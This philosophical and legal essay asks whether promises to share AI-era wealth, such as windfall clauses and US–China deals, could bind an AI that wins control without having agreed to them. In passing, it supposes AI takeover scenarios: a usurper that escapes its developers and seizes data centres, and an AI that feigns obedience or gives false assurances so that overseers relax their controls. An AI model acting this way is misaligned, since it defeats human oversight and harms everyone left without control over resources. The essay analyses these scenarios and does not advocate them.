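# Whether Promises Made Among Humans Can Bind an AI That Never Agreed to Them

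## A sharing agreement among humans and an AI that never signed it

A sharing agreement is a promise, made before anyone knows who will control advanced artificial intelligence (AI), that whoever gains control will give the others a stated share of future resources. Its signatories could be companies, states or private citizens. The idea assumes that AI could become far more capable than people and give whoever controls it a lasting hold over most of the world's wealth. If that is right, people who might lose have an obvious interest in settling terms early, and so do people who might win, since nobody yet knows who will.

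But the winner might not be a signatory, or even human. An AI system could gain control of most resources without ever having agreed to share them. This report calls such a system an AI victor. Whether the promise can bind an AI victor, meaning place it under an obligation, depends on how anyone comes to owe what somebody else promised, and that question is older than computers. For example, two neighbours may agree that whoever buys the empty house nearby will share its well with them. Their wording covers the buyer, but it is much less clear that the buyer owes them any water.

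The amounts at stake could be very large. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen within a decade if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. They estimate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would raise energy use a hundredfold, and that solar farms in space could collect over a billion times more than that.

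A sharing agreement is narrower than what policy researchers call benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for any effort to speed up international access to AI's benefits, including gifts of computing power and cheap access to AI systems. Much of that could begin now and continue regardless of who is ahead in the race. A sharing agreement concerns what the winner does after winning, and it specifies a share. It also differs from a treaty to call off the race, which aims to have no winner. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from advancing towards superintelligence.

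### Why the promise has to come first

A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy on the house, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a March 2026 paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses this comparison and applies it to the United States and China in a worked example. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) In the example, each country now controls 10 units of resources. Each believes that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything, and that the odds are even. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. They could instead agree in advance to hold 5,000 each.

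The gamble and the deal have about the same average payoff, since half of 10,001 is 5,000.5. The deal has the higher expected utility because Forethought assumes that both powers are averse to risk and care about the order of magnitude of their resources. Utility is then the base-10 logarithm of resources, so 1 unit has a utility of 0, 100 units have a utility of 2, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A guaranteed 100 units has the same utility, so each power should be indifferent between accepting that and racing for everything. The deal offers each power fifty times as much.

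Together, the powers need only 200 units to be as well off as they would be in the race, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. The surplus shrinks as the odds grow lopsided, to 6,016 units when one side has a 90% chance of winning, 879 at 99%, and nothing once the result is certain. Suppose the odds are even today, and both sides expect next year's news to move them to 90–10 one way or the other. Waiting for the news will destroy 3,784 units of surplus whichever side it favors. Forethought proves the general version. Today's probability is the best forecast of tomorrow's, and the surplus is a concave function of that probability, so on average delay can only reduce the surplus, and powers must strike such deals "early or never".

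Once one power has won, the same arithmetic favors breaking the deal. The winner could keep all 10,000 units, but it owes 5,000 of them to a rival that has nothing left to offer in return. Forethought accepts that the winner would have a strong self-interested reason to defect, and much of the paper is about ways to prevent this, including enforcement by AI systems that both sides trust. The paper treats AI as a tool, with the two powers as the only possible winners.

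### A third possible winner

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that a state with a decisive lead in the same rivalry could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy. But they argue that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", and that an analysis that omits this possibility is drastically incomplete.

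Forethought's figures extend easily to that case. This example, which is an illustration and not a forecast, gives an AI a 30% chance of winning and each of the two powers a 35% chance. If the AI wins and shares nothing, each power is left with 1 unit. Under the pledge, the winner keeps half and divides the rest among the other signatories.

- Without the pledge, each power has a 35% chance of 10,000 units and a 65% chance of 1. Expected utility is 0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × 0 = 1.4. That is worth 10^1.4, or about 25 certain units.
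- Now suppose the powers sign, a human winner pays and an AI victor does not. Each power ends up with 5,000 units in 70% of cases, whichever of the two wins, and with 1 unit in the other 30%. The logarithm of 5,000 is 3.699, so expected utility is 0.7 × 3.699 = 2.589, worth about 388 certain units.
- If an AI victor paid as well, it would keep 5,000 units and give each power 2,500, whose logarithm is 3.398. Expected utility becomes 0.7 × 3.699 + 0.3 × 3.398 = 3.609, worth about 4,060 certain units.

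So the pledge is worth signing even for a power that expects nothing from the AI, since 388 is more than fifteen times 25. The AI's compliance would multiply its value by ten again. How much hangs on that compliance depends on how likely an AI victor is:

| Chance of an AI victor | No pledge | Pledge, AI ignores it | Pledge, AI complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 63 | 2,130 | 4,670 |
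| 30% | 25 | 388 | 4,060 |
| 50% | 10 | 71 | 3,540 |

*Value of each situation to one power, in certain units.*

These numbers assume that a human winner always keeps the pledge, which is doubtful given Forethought's own worry about defection. But signing would still be worthwhile if a human winner kept it only half the time and an AI winner never did. Signing would then be worth as much as a guaranteed 99 units or so, compared with 25 for not signing.

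The assumption of logarithmic utility matters more. A power that valued every unit equally would expect about 3,500 units with or without the pledge, because what it might receive if it lost would only offset what it might give up if it won. If the AI also complied, that expectation would rise to 4,250, so the power's whole gain from the agreement would come from the AI's share.

This arithmetic gives the AI no reason to share. Each of the two powers promised to give the other 5,000 units if it won, in exchange for a claim to 5,000 if it lost. Forethought loosely compares their position to the veil of ignorance, the device that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used to ask what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. An AI victor was never in that position. It may not even have existed when the agreement was signed, and nobody offered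 it a share in case it lost.

### Pledges by companies, states and citizens

The best-known company version is the Windfall Clause. Philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed it, according to *Windfall clause*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, and researchers at Oxford worked it out in detail. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) describes a commitment by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large profits, which each firm would make before it had a serious prospect of earning them. In a longer report, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that firms would "bindingly agree" to this, so the commitment was meant to be more than a statement of good intentions.

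The amount is calculated like an income tax, with brackets based on the firm's profits as a share of gross world product. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A firm with profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe 1% of $2.41 trillion plus 20% of $2.32 trillion, or about $488 billion for the year.

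That is an enormous gift, but signing costs little while such profits remain unlikely. Assuming a 1% chance of them by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected present cost at roughly $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They also use this low expected cost to argue that company directors may lawfully sign, because American courts judge a corporate decision by how it looked at the time. They compare signing to granting stock options, which can be a modest grant when made and turn out to be worth billions.

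No major AI company committed to a windfall clause by the 2025 deadline in Metaculus' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020). Users of the forecasting platform gave it a 1% chance, and the question resolved "No" in February 2025.

Companies and their founders have since floated other ways to share. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The company describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). That July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report of such talks. A stake would change who owns the firm now, whereas a windfall clause creates a claim on a future winner. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to philanthropy,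 according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount*, but the pledge commits only the founders, not the company.

An example among states is the deal Forethought proposes between the United States and China. The proposal describes deals between major powers as the most promising of the early agreements and also the hardest to bring about. A more modest version might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. The precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, whose signatories provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they did not know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. But if an AI is in control when the 20 years end, the signatories will have no bargaining power, and the agreement will no longer determine who gets what.

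Anyone can sign *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a petition by the basic-income campaigner Scott Santens. Signers promise to "invest meaningfully from any AI-related earnings" in efforts to bring about an unconditional AI dividend for everyone. The founding signatories include the economist Vernon Smith, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Naming an amount is optional, and the shares of income named range from 0.25% to 90%. The pledge is loose as a sharing agreement because it sets no common share and does not define winning. Its argument is that AI's capabilities come from everyone's work, so everyone has a claim on the gains. If that argument is sound, it may apply to people who never signed anything, and perhaps to machines too.

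The payer in all of these schemes is a person, a firm or a state. The Windfall Clause applies to a signatory's profits, and the citizens' pledge applies to a signer's earnings. An AI that had taken over the economy might have no profits or earnings, and the humans who signed might have none left to share.

### Delegate, successor and usurper

"An AI wins" can describe very different events, and some seem to offer better prospects than others for holding the winner to the pledge. Suppose a company has signed a windfall clause.

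In one version, the company's directors let an AI system run the business. The system negotiates, invests and builds in the company's name so well that it comes to control most of the world's resources, while still taking its general aims from the board. This AI is a **delegate**, meaning it acts for a signatory.

In another version, nobody gives the AI such a mandate. Over some years it becomes a signatory's treasurer, general counsel and chief executive, while the human owners die, sell their stakes or stop attending meetings. The bank accounts stay open and the contracts stay in force. Nobody is overthrown, and it would be hard to name the day the humans stopped being in charge. This AI is a **successor**, meaning that it has taken over a signatory's offices and assets without a break in continuity.

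A **usurper** is an AI that seizes control from everyone. It may have escaped from the company that signed, from a rival that refused to sign, or from a university laboratory that didn't know about the clause. It holds the data centres and power stations because nobody can take them back, and it doesn't act on anyone's behalf.

These cases differ in how the AI gains power, not necessarily in its goals. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could gain power by any of these routes. It might serve as an obedient delegate only as long as obedience was useful to it. A usurper could in principle mean well, having taken power because it concluded that humans were about to do something terrible with it.

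These categories also overlap. A delegate whose board stops giving instructions gradually becomes more like a successor. A usurper might keep the old ministries and companies running because they work, and keep answering letters in their name. It is hard to tell from the offices alone whether that much continuity makes the usurper a successor. The answer could matter a good deal, because people commonly think that whoever takes over a business takes over its debts.

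### Obligation, reason and compliance

Signatories who wonder whether they would ever receive their 2,500 units could be asking any of three questions, whose answers can differ: whether the AI has an obligation to pay, whether it has a reason to pay, and whether it will pay.

The AI's obligation, if it has one, could be legal or moral. A legal obligation requires a legal order, and a usurper may have abolished the courts that could declare one. A moral obligation doesn't require a court, but philosophers disagree about why promises bind the people who make them, let alone whether they can bind an outsider. Whether the AI has an obligation matters even if it never hands over the shares. If it owed the shares, the signatories who receive nothing are victims of a broken commitment; otherwise, any complaint they have must rest on something other than the agreement.

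Having a reason to comply is different from having an obligation to comply. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber has an excellent reason to do so but owes the robber nothing. Conversely, a borrower whose creditor has lost the only record of the loan still owes the money but may have no selfish reason to repay it. The robber's victim acts on an instrumental reason, one that exists only because the act serves a goal the agent already has, in this case staying alive. An AI victor might have an instrumental reason to share if sharing kept some other power friendly. Philosophers have long disputed whether an obligation by itself would give a reason to an agent that cared nothing for obligations.

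Predicting whether the AI will comply doesn't require deciding whether it owes the shares or has good reason to hand them over. An AI might hand over half of everything because its training left it with a fixed habit of carrying out written agreements. It might leave half the resources alone because it had no use for them, which would look like compliance. Or it might accept that it owed the shares, have good reason to hand them over, and still fail to do so because some part of its machinery did something else.

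The arithmetic depends only on this prediction, which need not be certain. With a 30% chance of an AI victor, an AI that complied in one case out of three would raise the value of the pledge to each power from 388 certain units to about 850, and one that complied in two cases out of three would raise it to about 1,860. A drafter who left AI victors out of the text, on the ground that no promise could ever bind them, would give up that possible gain by confusing whether an AI is bound with whether it would comply. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer an obligation from compliance. If an AI reliably kept agreements it never made, the signatories would know what to expect from it, but not whether it owed them anything.

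## The view that only those who promise are bound

On this view, an AI victor owes nothing under a sharing agreement because it never promised anything. People already reason this way about each other. If two colleagues agree that a third will drive them to the airport, the third can refuse without breaking her word.

The wording of the pledge makes little difference. A company might pledge to share if it wins. If an AI wins instead, the condition is not met and the company has broken no promise. Or the company might pledge that whoever wins will share, but it may not control what the winner does. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*, held that promises about other people's things or actions are void. At most, the company has promised to do what it can to make the winner share.

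The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) says that promises differ from most other duties in two ways. People take them on voluntarily, and they owe them only to those they made the promise to, whereas everyone has a duty not to harm anyone else. Philosophers disagree about how a few words can create a duty at all, and each explanation might include a reason that would also bind an AI that said nothing.

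### Hume's convention

David Hume thought creating a duty by an act of will was as mysterious as transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that morality depends on feelings. A new obligation would therefore need a new feeling, and nobody can produce a feeling just by willing it. He concluded that people must have invented promising.

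He explained the invention with an example of two farmers. One has corn that is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but they don't care about each other, and whoever helps first may get nothing back. Neither helps, and both lose their harvest. People solved this problem by adopting a form of words, "I promise". The penalty for using these words and then failing to perform is that the speaker can never expect to be trusted again. Self-interest is therefore the first obligation to keep a promise. A moral feeling in favour of keeping promises develops later, with some help from education and politicians.

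On this account, a promise binds only whoever says the words of promising, and an AI that has won control of most of the world's resources hasn't said them. Hume would excuse even a speaker who said them without knowing what they meant. The penalty for breaking a promise is the loss of others' trust, which such an AI may not need.

Hume thought that society bends the rules of promising to suit its interests. That is why a badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon has to pay, while a man who promises money to a robber doesn't, although both promised out of fear. Perhaps people could bend the rules again and declare that a sharing agreement binds whoever ends up with the resources. But Hume's conventions arise when each person has an interest in the practice and lets the others know it, and here humans would be making a rule for an AI that might have no interest in it. Even if humans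 came to accept the rule among themselves, it would be about holding resources, which makes it closer to property or taxation than to promising.

### Raz's normative power

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz found promising much less mysterious. He held that people have normative powers, which are abilities to change rights and duties by acts intended to change them, and that people have such a power only if it is valuable for them to have it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Raz says promising is valuable because of the control it gives people over their own lives. A violinist who can promise to play at a wedding can get work that she couldn't get if the couple could only hope she would turn up.

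A power to commit other people would have the opposite effect. If the couple could oblige the violinist to play by promising each other that she would, she would have less control over her life. So the reason for having the power is also a reason to let people bind only themselves with it. H. L. A. Hart, whose 1955 essay on natural rights helped revive this kind of theory, wrote that when a right arises from a special transaction such as a promise, only the parties have the right or the corresponding duty.

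Raz also held that a promise gives the person who made it a reason to keep it, and a second reason to disregard most of the considerations against keeping it. An AI victor that made no promise has neither reason. It can weigh sharing against any other use of the resources, as a person might weigh a request from a charity they had never pledged to support.

One objection is that some normative powers can impose duties on other people. A parliament can bind citizens who voted against it, and Raz's definition covers institutions as well as individuals. If a power exists because it is valuable, and it would be valuable for humans to be able to put an AI victor under a duty before it existed, perhaps the signatories have that power. But they would then be claiming the authority to legislate, and would need to show that it is good for a few companies or states to have such authority over agents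 with no say in its use, including the billions of people who also didn't sign. Even if they could show this, the AI's duty would come from their authority to make rules for it rather than from their promise.

### Scanlon's assured expectations

T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of what it does to the person who was counting on it. Under his Principle F, an obligation arises when A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something, knows that B wants assurance of this, means to provide it, and has good reason to think B has been assured. Both must also know all of this about each other. A must then do the thing unless B releases A or there is some special justification for not doing it.

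An AI victor fails the first condition. The signatories may well expect a share, and may have borrowed money against it. But the people who drafted the agreement created that expectation, and the AI did nothing to encourage it. Judith Jarvis Thomson's version treats a promise as an invitation to rely on someone, and it requires people to have suffered from relying on the promise. Signatories who had borrowed against their shares would meet that requirement, but the AI never invited them to rely on it. Their complaint would be against whoever told them the AI would pay.

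Principle F would apply to some AI victors, such as an AI that runs a company and assures its board and rivals every quarter that it will carry out the firm's windfall clause. They believe the AI and relax their controls, and two years later it takes over. Because the AI led them to expect a share and knew that they wanted the assurance, it now has an obligation to pay. The obligation is serious, since Scanlon bases the principle on a duty not to manipulate people unfairly. But it comes from the AI's own assurances, and would exist even if no human had signed anything.

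A harder case is an AI that says nothing while everyone around it plainly assumes it will share. If it stays quiet to keep them calm, it might be deliberately leading them to expect a share. An AI that just fails to correct them probably isn't doing that, so it hasn't promised anything, though it may still have been dishonest.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert sees a promise as a joint commitment by two parties to endorse, as a body, a plan in which one of them does a certain thing. Unlike two separate personal decisions, a joint commitment requires each party to openly express readiness to be committed along with the other. It takes effect once it is common knowledge that both have done so.

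This account doesn't bind outsiders either, although it allows a group to endorse a plan that has a role for one. If a film club resolves that the mayor will open its festival, the members are committed to the plan, but the mayor isn't, because she never expressed any readiness to take part. For the same reason, an AI victor isn't committed to a plan that humans made with a role for it.

Gilbert holds that each party to a joint commitment must do what it can, together with the others, to satisfy it. If the signatories jointly endorsed a plan in which any winner shares, they may owe each other a serious effort to build AI systems that would follow the plan. A company that made no such effort could be in breach even though its AI was not.

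### Promising on the AI's behalf

These accounts would matter less if someone else could make the promise for the AI. Philosophers have recently done a lot to broaden the range of people who can receive a promise. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include the dead, small children, and people the promisor hasn't yet identified. One proposal is that parents who promise their young child a good education can also accept the promise on the child's behalf, because they are already responsible for the child.

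A developer might claim a similar role towards its AI, but the parents in this example are accepting a benefit, as they might accept a birthday present for the child. If they instead promised the neighbours half of everything the child ever earns, nobody would think that the child owed the neighbours the money at the age of thirty. Adults sometimes make promises through an agent, such as a lawyer or a broker, but they choose the agent and authorise the deal. An AI that didn't exist when the agreement was signed could have done neither.

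An AI's obedience while working for a signatory is weak evidence that it tacitly agreed to anything, let alone to an agreement about what it should do after it stopped obeying. Seventeenth-century writers readily inferred tacit agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pufendorf's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Pufendorf thought that children tacitly consent to their parents' authority, and he based even slavery on an express or tacit pact. But he also held that a master who put a slave in chains, except as punishment for a crime, released the slave from the pact, because there is no pact without trust. An AI whose developers monitor everything it does and can shut it down at any moment has probably not received the sort of trust that Pufendorf had in mind.

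A company can sign a contract without its servers' consent, but the servers owe nothing under it. Some readers will object that an AI's consent matters no more than a server's. This may be true of many AI systems, but those systems would owe nothing either. For a promise to bind an AI that never made it, the AI would have to be enough of an agent to owe people things, even though its own agreement didn't count.

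### Privity and third states

The law of contract has the same limit. Under the rule of privity, a contract gives rights and duties only to its parties. A homeowner and a roofer can't make the man next door liable for half the bill, even if the new roof will keep his wall dry. Many legal systems now sometimes let a third party enforce a promise made for their benefit, but they have been much less willing to let two people impose a debt on a third. Land law lets some burdens pass to later buyers, but usually only if an earlier owner accepted them. The two neighbours who agree that whoever buys the empty house will share its well don't own the house, so their agreement doesn't bind the buyer.

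If states made the sharing agreement, the relevant law would be the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 34 sets the general rule that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state (one that isn't a party to it) without that state's consent. The next two articles explain what counts as consent, which differs for obligations and rights.

- Under Article 35, a third state acquires an obligation only if the parties intended the treaty to create one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing.
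- Under Article 36, it acquires a right if the parties intended to give it one and it assents. Its assent "shall be presumed" until there is some indication to the contrary, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

Suppose two countries sign a treaty about a canal. One clause gives a third country free passage, and another requires it to pay a tenth of the dredging costs, whether or not its ships use the canal. The third country doesn't respond. It may send its ships through, but it owes nothing for the dredging.

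The difference makes sense because a country that doesn't want a right can decline it or not use it, so presuming that it agrees does little harm. But if silence were enough to create a duty, any two countries could tax a third by agreeing between themselves to do so.

Under a sharing agreement, outsiders can therefore acquire rights more easily than duties. If the United States and China agreed that the winner would give every country a share, and intended this to create a right, countries that never signed could acquire that right without doing anything. Even if an AI victor had the same standing as a third state, it would have to accept in writing any duty to pay them. If it stayed silent, a clause recognising its title to the 5,000 units it was supposed to keep could still take effect, but a clause requiring it to hand over the other 5,000 could not.

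Drafters might try to get around this by making the right conditional. A state that exercises a right under Article 36 has to comply with the treaty's conditions for exercising it, so if the dredging fee were a condition of passage, the third country would have to pay it to use the canal. It could still avoid the fee by not using the canal. The signatories could likewise recognise an AI's title to half the resources only if it shared the rest, but the AI would have a duty to share only if it claimed the title. An AI that already held all the resources might see no need to claim it.

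Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted an obligation, ending or changing it requires the consent of both the parties and the third state, unless they have agreed otherwise. The parties also can't revoke a third state's right without its consent if they intended that consent to be required. These rules would give real force to an AI's acceptance if they applied to AI systems and if anyone could obtain that acceptance.

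The Convention's rules on third states don't currently apply to an AI, because the Convention covers treaties between states and a third state has to be a state. A drafter therefore can't put an AI under a duty merely by calling it a third state. This doesn't settle what would happen if states made an agreement with an AI, because Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements between states and "other subjects of international law".

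### Could custom reach an AI?

Under Article 38, a treaty rule can bind a state that never joined the treaty if the rule becomes customary international law. Custom arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If nearly all countries spent fifty years obeying a treaty's rule about rescuing ships, in the belief that the law required it, a country that never signed the treaty might have to obey the rule too.

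It is hard to see how this could happen with a rule for whoever wins control of most of the world's resources. There will be no practice before the first winner appears, and there may never be a second. States could build a practice of smaller payments, perhaps by sharing AI revenue every year and declaring that the law required it. That might support a rule about sharing revenue, but extending the rule to half of everything would be difficult, especially if the states that had been paying 1% never believed they owed more.

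The other difficulty is that customary rules of this kind bind states. An AI that governed through an existing state might inherit that state's customary duties, but only through its position there, so this would help more with a successor than with a usurper. States could also try to recognise advanced AI systems as subjects of international law with duties of their own. They would need to do so before an AI won power, since afterwards its own conduct could make up most of the practice that counts towards customary law.

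All of this is consistent with the view that only those who promise are bound by the promise. A customary duty binds a state that never signed the original treaty because of what states in general do and accept as law. The treaty may have supplied the wording, but such a state could have the duty even after the treaty had lapsed.

### Hobbes's sovereign

The closest precedent in political philosophy is a ruler who holds power because of other people's promises. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described people who create a state by covenanting with one another. Each agrees to treat the sovereign's actions as their own, whichever person or assembly the majority chooses for the role. The sovereign doesn't covenant with any of them and so can't breach the covenant, which means the subjects can never cite a breach as grounds for disobedience.

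Hobbes gave several reasons why the sovereign couldn't have made a covenant beforehand. It couldn't be with the people as a whole, because until they have a sovereign they are a crowd, not a single party. Separate covenants with each person would become void once the sovereign took power, because each subject has authorised everything the sovereign does, and anyone who complained of a breach would be complaining about his own act. There would also be no judge to decide whether the sovereign had breached a covenant, so force would settle the dispute. He added that covenants without public force behind them are only "words and breath".

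An AI victor resembles Hobbes's sovereign in that the humans made their promises to each other and it made none. But Hobbes's subjects meant to create a ruler, and they authorised whatever it did. The signatories of a sharing agreement meant to limit the winner, and no one authorised a usurper to take power. A usurper therefore couldn't argue, as Hobbes's sovereign could, that subjects who complain about its acts are really complaining about themselves, and no one would have promised to obey it.

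Using Hobbes to excuse the AI is risky, because his claim that promises have no force without a power strong enough to compel performance could also excuse a human winner. Once one of Forethought's two powers had won, no one could compel it to keep its promises. The argument would then free everyone, including those who signed. The view that only promisors are bound needs just the simpler point that the AI was not a party.

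An AI that owes the signatories nothing under their agreement also has no claims under it. Hobbes thought that people who refuse to accept the sovereign remain in a condition of war, where anyone may destroy them without injustice. Similarly, if the signatories had found the AI while it was still weak and shut it down, it couldn't have complained that they broke a promise to it.

### The replies of Locke and Pufendorf

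In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke thought that nobody would accept an arrangement like the one Hobbes described. Everyone leaving the state of nature would agree to live under laws except one man, who would keep all his natural liberty and gain a great deal of power. People would have to be very foolish, Locke wrote, to protect themselves against polecats and foxes and then think it safe "to be devoured by lions". He held that nobody in civil society can be exempt from its laws, and that a ruler against whom there is no appeal is still in the state of nature with respect to his subjects.

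This is a good reason not to appoint an absolute ruler. It is a weaker objection to a sharing agreement that leaves out AI, because the signatories aren't giving the AI anything. They are agreeing to limits on one another while failing to restrain the AI. As the earlier arithmetic showed, they can still have good reason to sign a pledge that a victorious AI would ignore, as long as signing doesn't make them careless about the AI.

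Locke's account of agreement supports the view that humans' promises cannot bind an AI that never agreed to them. He argued that because people are naturally free, equal and independent, nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. Any number of people may form a community because this does not harm the freedom of everyone else, who are "left as they were". Locke was writing about humans, and it is disputable whether an AI has any natural freedom to lose. If it does, his argument implies that a compact among humans does not bind it.

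Pufendorf replied that rulers do make promises. He divided the founding of a state into two agreements with a decree between them. First, people agree with each other to unite for their security. They then decide by majority vote what form of government to have. Finally, the citizens and their chosen ruler exchange promises, with the citizens promising obedience. Pufendorf devoted several sections of his treatise to Hobbes's case for a single covenant and judged Hobbes's reason for it "insufficient".

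Pufendorf also allowed for limited sovereignty, where people submit on condition that the ruler first accepts certain terms, such as the existing fundamental laws. A ruler who accepted those terms wrongs the subjects by violating them. Even then, Pufendorf thought the subjects could rarely refuse to obey, since disobedience would undermine the security they had set up the state to get.

This answers Hobbes by making the ruler a party to the agreement, so it keeps the rule that only parties are bound. It would apply to an AI that accepted a position on stated terms. If a company's board made an AI its chief executive on condition that it honour the windfall clause, and the AI was able to agree and did, its later refusal would break its own promise. A usurper would have made no such agreement, and neither would an AI that gradually took over the chief executive's work without anyone offering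 it the job. The second agreement might therefore be missing even when a company had continued without interruption.

### Duties that don't come from the promise

There is a strong case that the promise itself doesn't bind an AI victor. Only a very unusual theory of promising would let one agent's words create a duty for another who neither spoke nor authorised the speaker, and the main exceptions in law depend on something besides the original agreement.

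But an AI that isn't bound by a promise may still have a duty not to keep everything. Someone who finds a wallet in the street shouldn't keep it, even though they never promised to return it. Hobbes accepted a similar distinction even for his sovereign, who could commit "iniquity" without committing injustice, because Hobbes defined injustice as breaking a covenant. Hume thought that people would help someone in misery out of ordinary humanity, without having promised to. And under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty, or finds that the treaty was invalid, still has any duty that international law imposes independently of the treaty.

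An AI victor might likewise owe something because it accepted benefits from the agreement, because it took over a signatory's position, or because people had a claim on the resources before anyone promised to share them. If it refused to hand over the 5,000 units, the signatories couldn't fairly accuse it of breaking its word, so they would need one of these other grounds to claim it owed them anything.

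## The view that taking a benefit brings a duty to honour the terms

A new employee who drinks the office coffee every morning can expect somebody to ask her to contribute to the coffee fund, and "I never joined" is a poor reply. The same reasoning might apply to an AI victor. It never promised to share, but if it gained from the sharing agreement, perhaps it has to accept its terms too.

Contract law has many rules about outsiders who benefit from other people's promises, but most concern what those outsiders can claim, and very few concern what they owe.

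### Rights for outsiders

In the leading American case, a man named Holly lent Fox $300 and mentioned that he owed Lawrence the same sum, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Lawrence v. Fox, 1859*. Fox promised Holly that he would pay Lawrence the next day but never did. Lawrence sued Fox, although the two had no contract, and a jury awarded him $344.66, including interest.

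New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the award in *Lawrence v Fox*. Judge Hiram Gray relied on the rule that when one person makes a promise to another for the benefit of a third, the third may sue on it. He added that the law presumes the third person accepts the promise until he shows otherwise. The Vienna Convention similarly presumes a state's assent to a right. Judge Comstock dissented. He thought that Lawrence had nothing to do with the promise, and that Holly could have changed his mind and asked for the money himself.

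The UK Parliament's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* made a similar exception to privity. An outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit them and the parties didn't intend otherwise. The contract has to identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider "need not be in existence" when the parties sign. In its explanatory notes, the Lord Chancellor's Department gives the examples of an unborn child and a company not yet incorporated. Once the outsider has told the promisor that they assent to the term, the parties normally can't cancel it without the outsider's consent.

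A windfall clause under English law could therefore give an enforceable claim to each person alive on the day a signatory's profits passed 1% of world product, including people born after the signing. American courts might also help people who had acted on the promise, such as a town that borrowed against its expected dividend. Metzger and Phillips (1988), in *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties*, describe how outsiders had begun to use promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise when someone foreseeably relied on it and only enforcement would avoid injustice.

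In all these cases, the defendant had made the promise. Lawrence could sue Fox because Fox had promised to pay. If a burglar had stolen the $300 from Fox, the decision would not have let Lawrence sue the burglar on Fox's promise, and a usurper is in the same position as the burglar.

Treating the AI as the outsider doesn't help the signatories, because these rules would give it rights but no debts. Those rights can come with conditions, however. Under the British Act, an outsider who enforces a term must follow the contract's other relevant terms, so if the contract sends disputes to arbitration, the outsider has to arbitrate. The Lord Chancellor's Department calls this a "conditional benefit" and distinguishes it from a "pure" burden, which the Act avoids imposing. This suggests that the signatories would do better to argue that an AI that takes a benefit under the agreement must also accept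 its conditions.

### The roads and sewers of a Liverpool estate

The best-known English authority for that argument is *Halsall v Brizell* (1957). A deed of 1851 let the owners of plots on a Liverpool estate use its roads and sewers, and the owners covenanted to pay part of the upkeep. A century later, some people who had bought houses there refused to pay an increased charge. They hadn't signed the deed, and Mr Justice Upjohn agreed that the estate's trustees couldn't sue them on the covenant. But he held that they had to pay if they wanted to keep using the roads and sewers, because only the deed gave them a right to do so.

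A later judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found a "pure principle" in such cases that anyone who gains from a deed must accept its burdens. The House of Lords rejected this in *Rhone v Stephens* (1994). A previous owner of a house had promised to keep a roof in repair, and the same deed gave the house and its neighbour rights of support from each other. The new owners didn't have to repair the roof, because the support they enjoyed had nothing to do with it and they couldn't have given up that support to save the cost of repairs.

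The Court of Appeal's *Davies & Ors v Jones & Anor* (2009) drew three conditions from these cases:

- The benefit and the burden must come from the same transaction.
- The benefit must be conditional on the burden, or the two must be reciprocal.
- The person who is supposed to bear the burden must have had a chance to reject the benefit.

The supermarket chain Lidl won that case without the judges needing to consider the second or third condition. It had taken over another buyer's contract for a building site, held back £100,000 until the land was cleared, and then kept all of it. The sellers argued that Lidl had to follow the contract's rules for releasing the money. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the documents that gave Lidl the land and the benefit of the contract imposed none of the first buyer's duties on it, though they could have made the benefit conditional on those duties.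 Anyone who drafts a sharing agreement and wants an AI that takes the benefits to accept the duties too should state that condition in the agreement.

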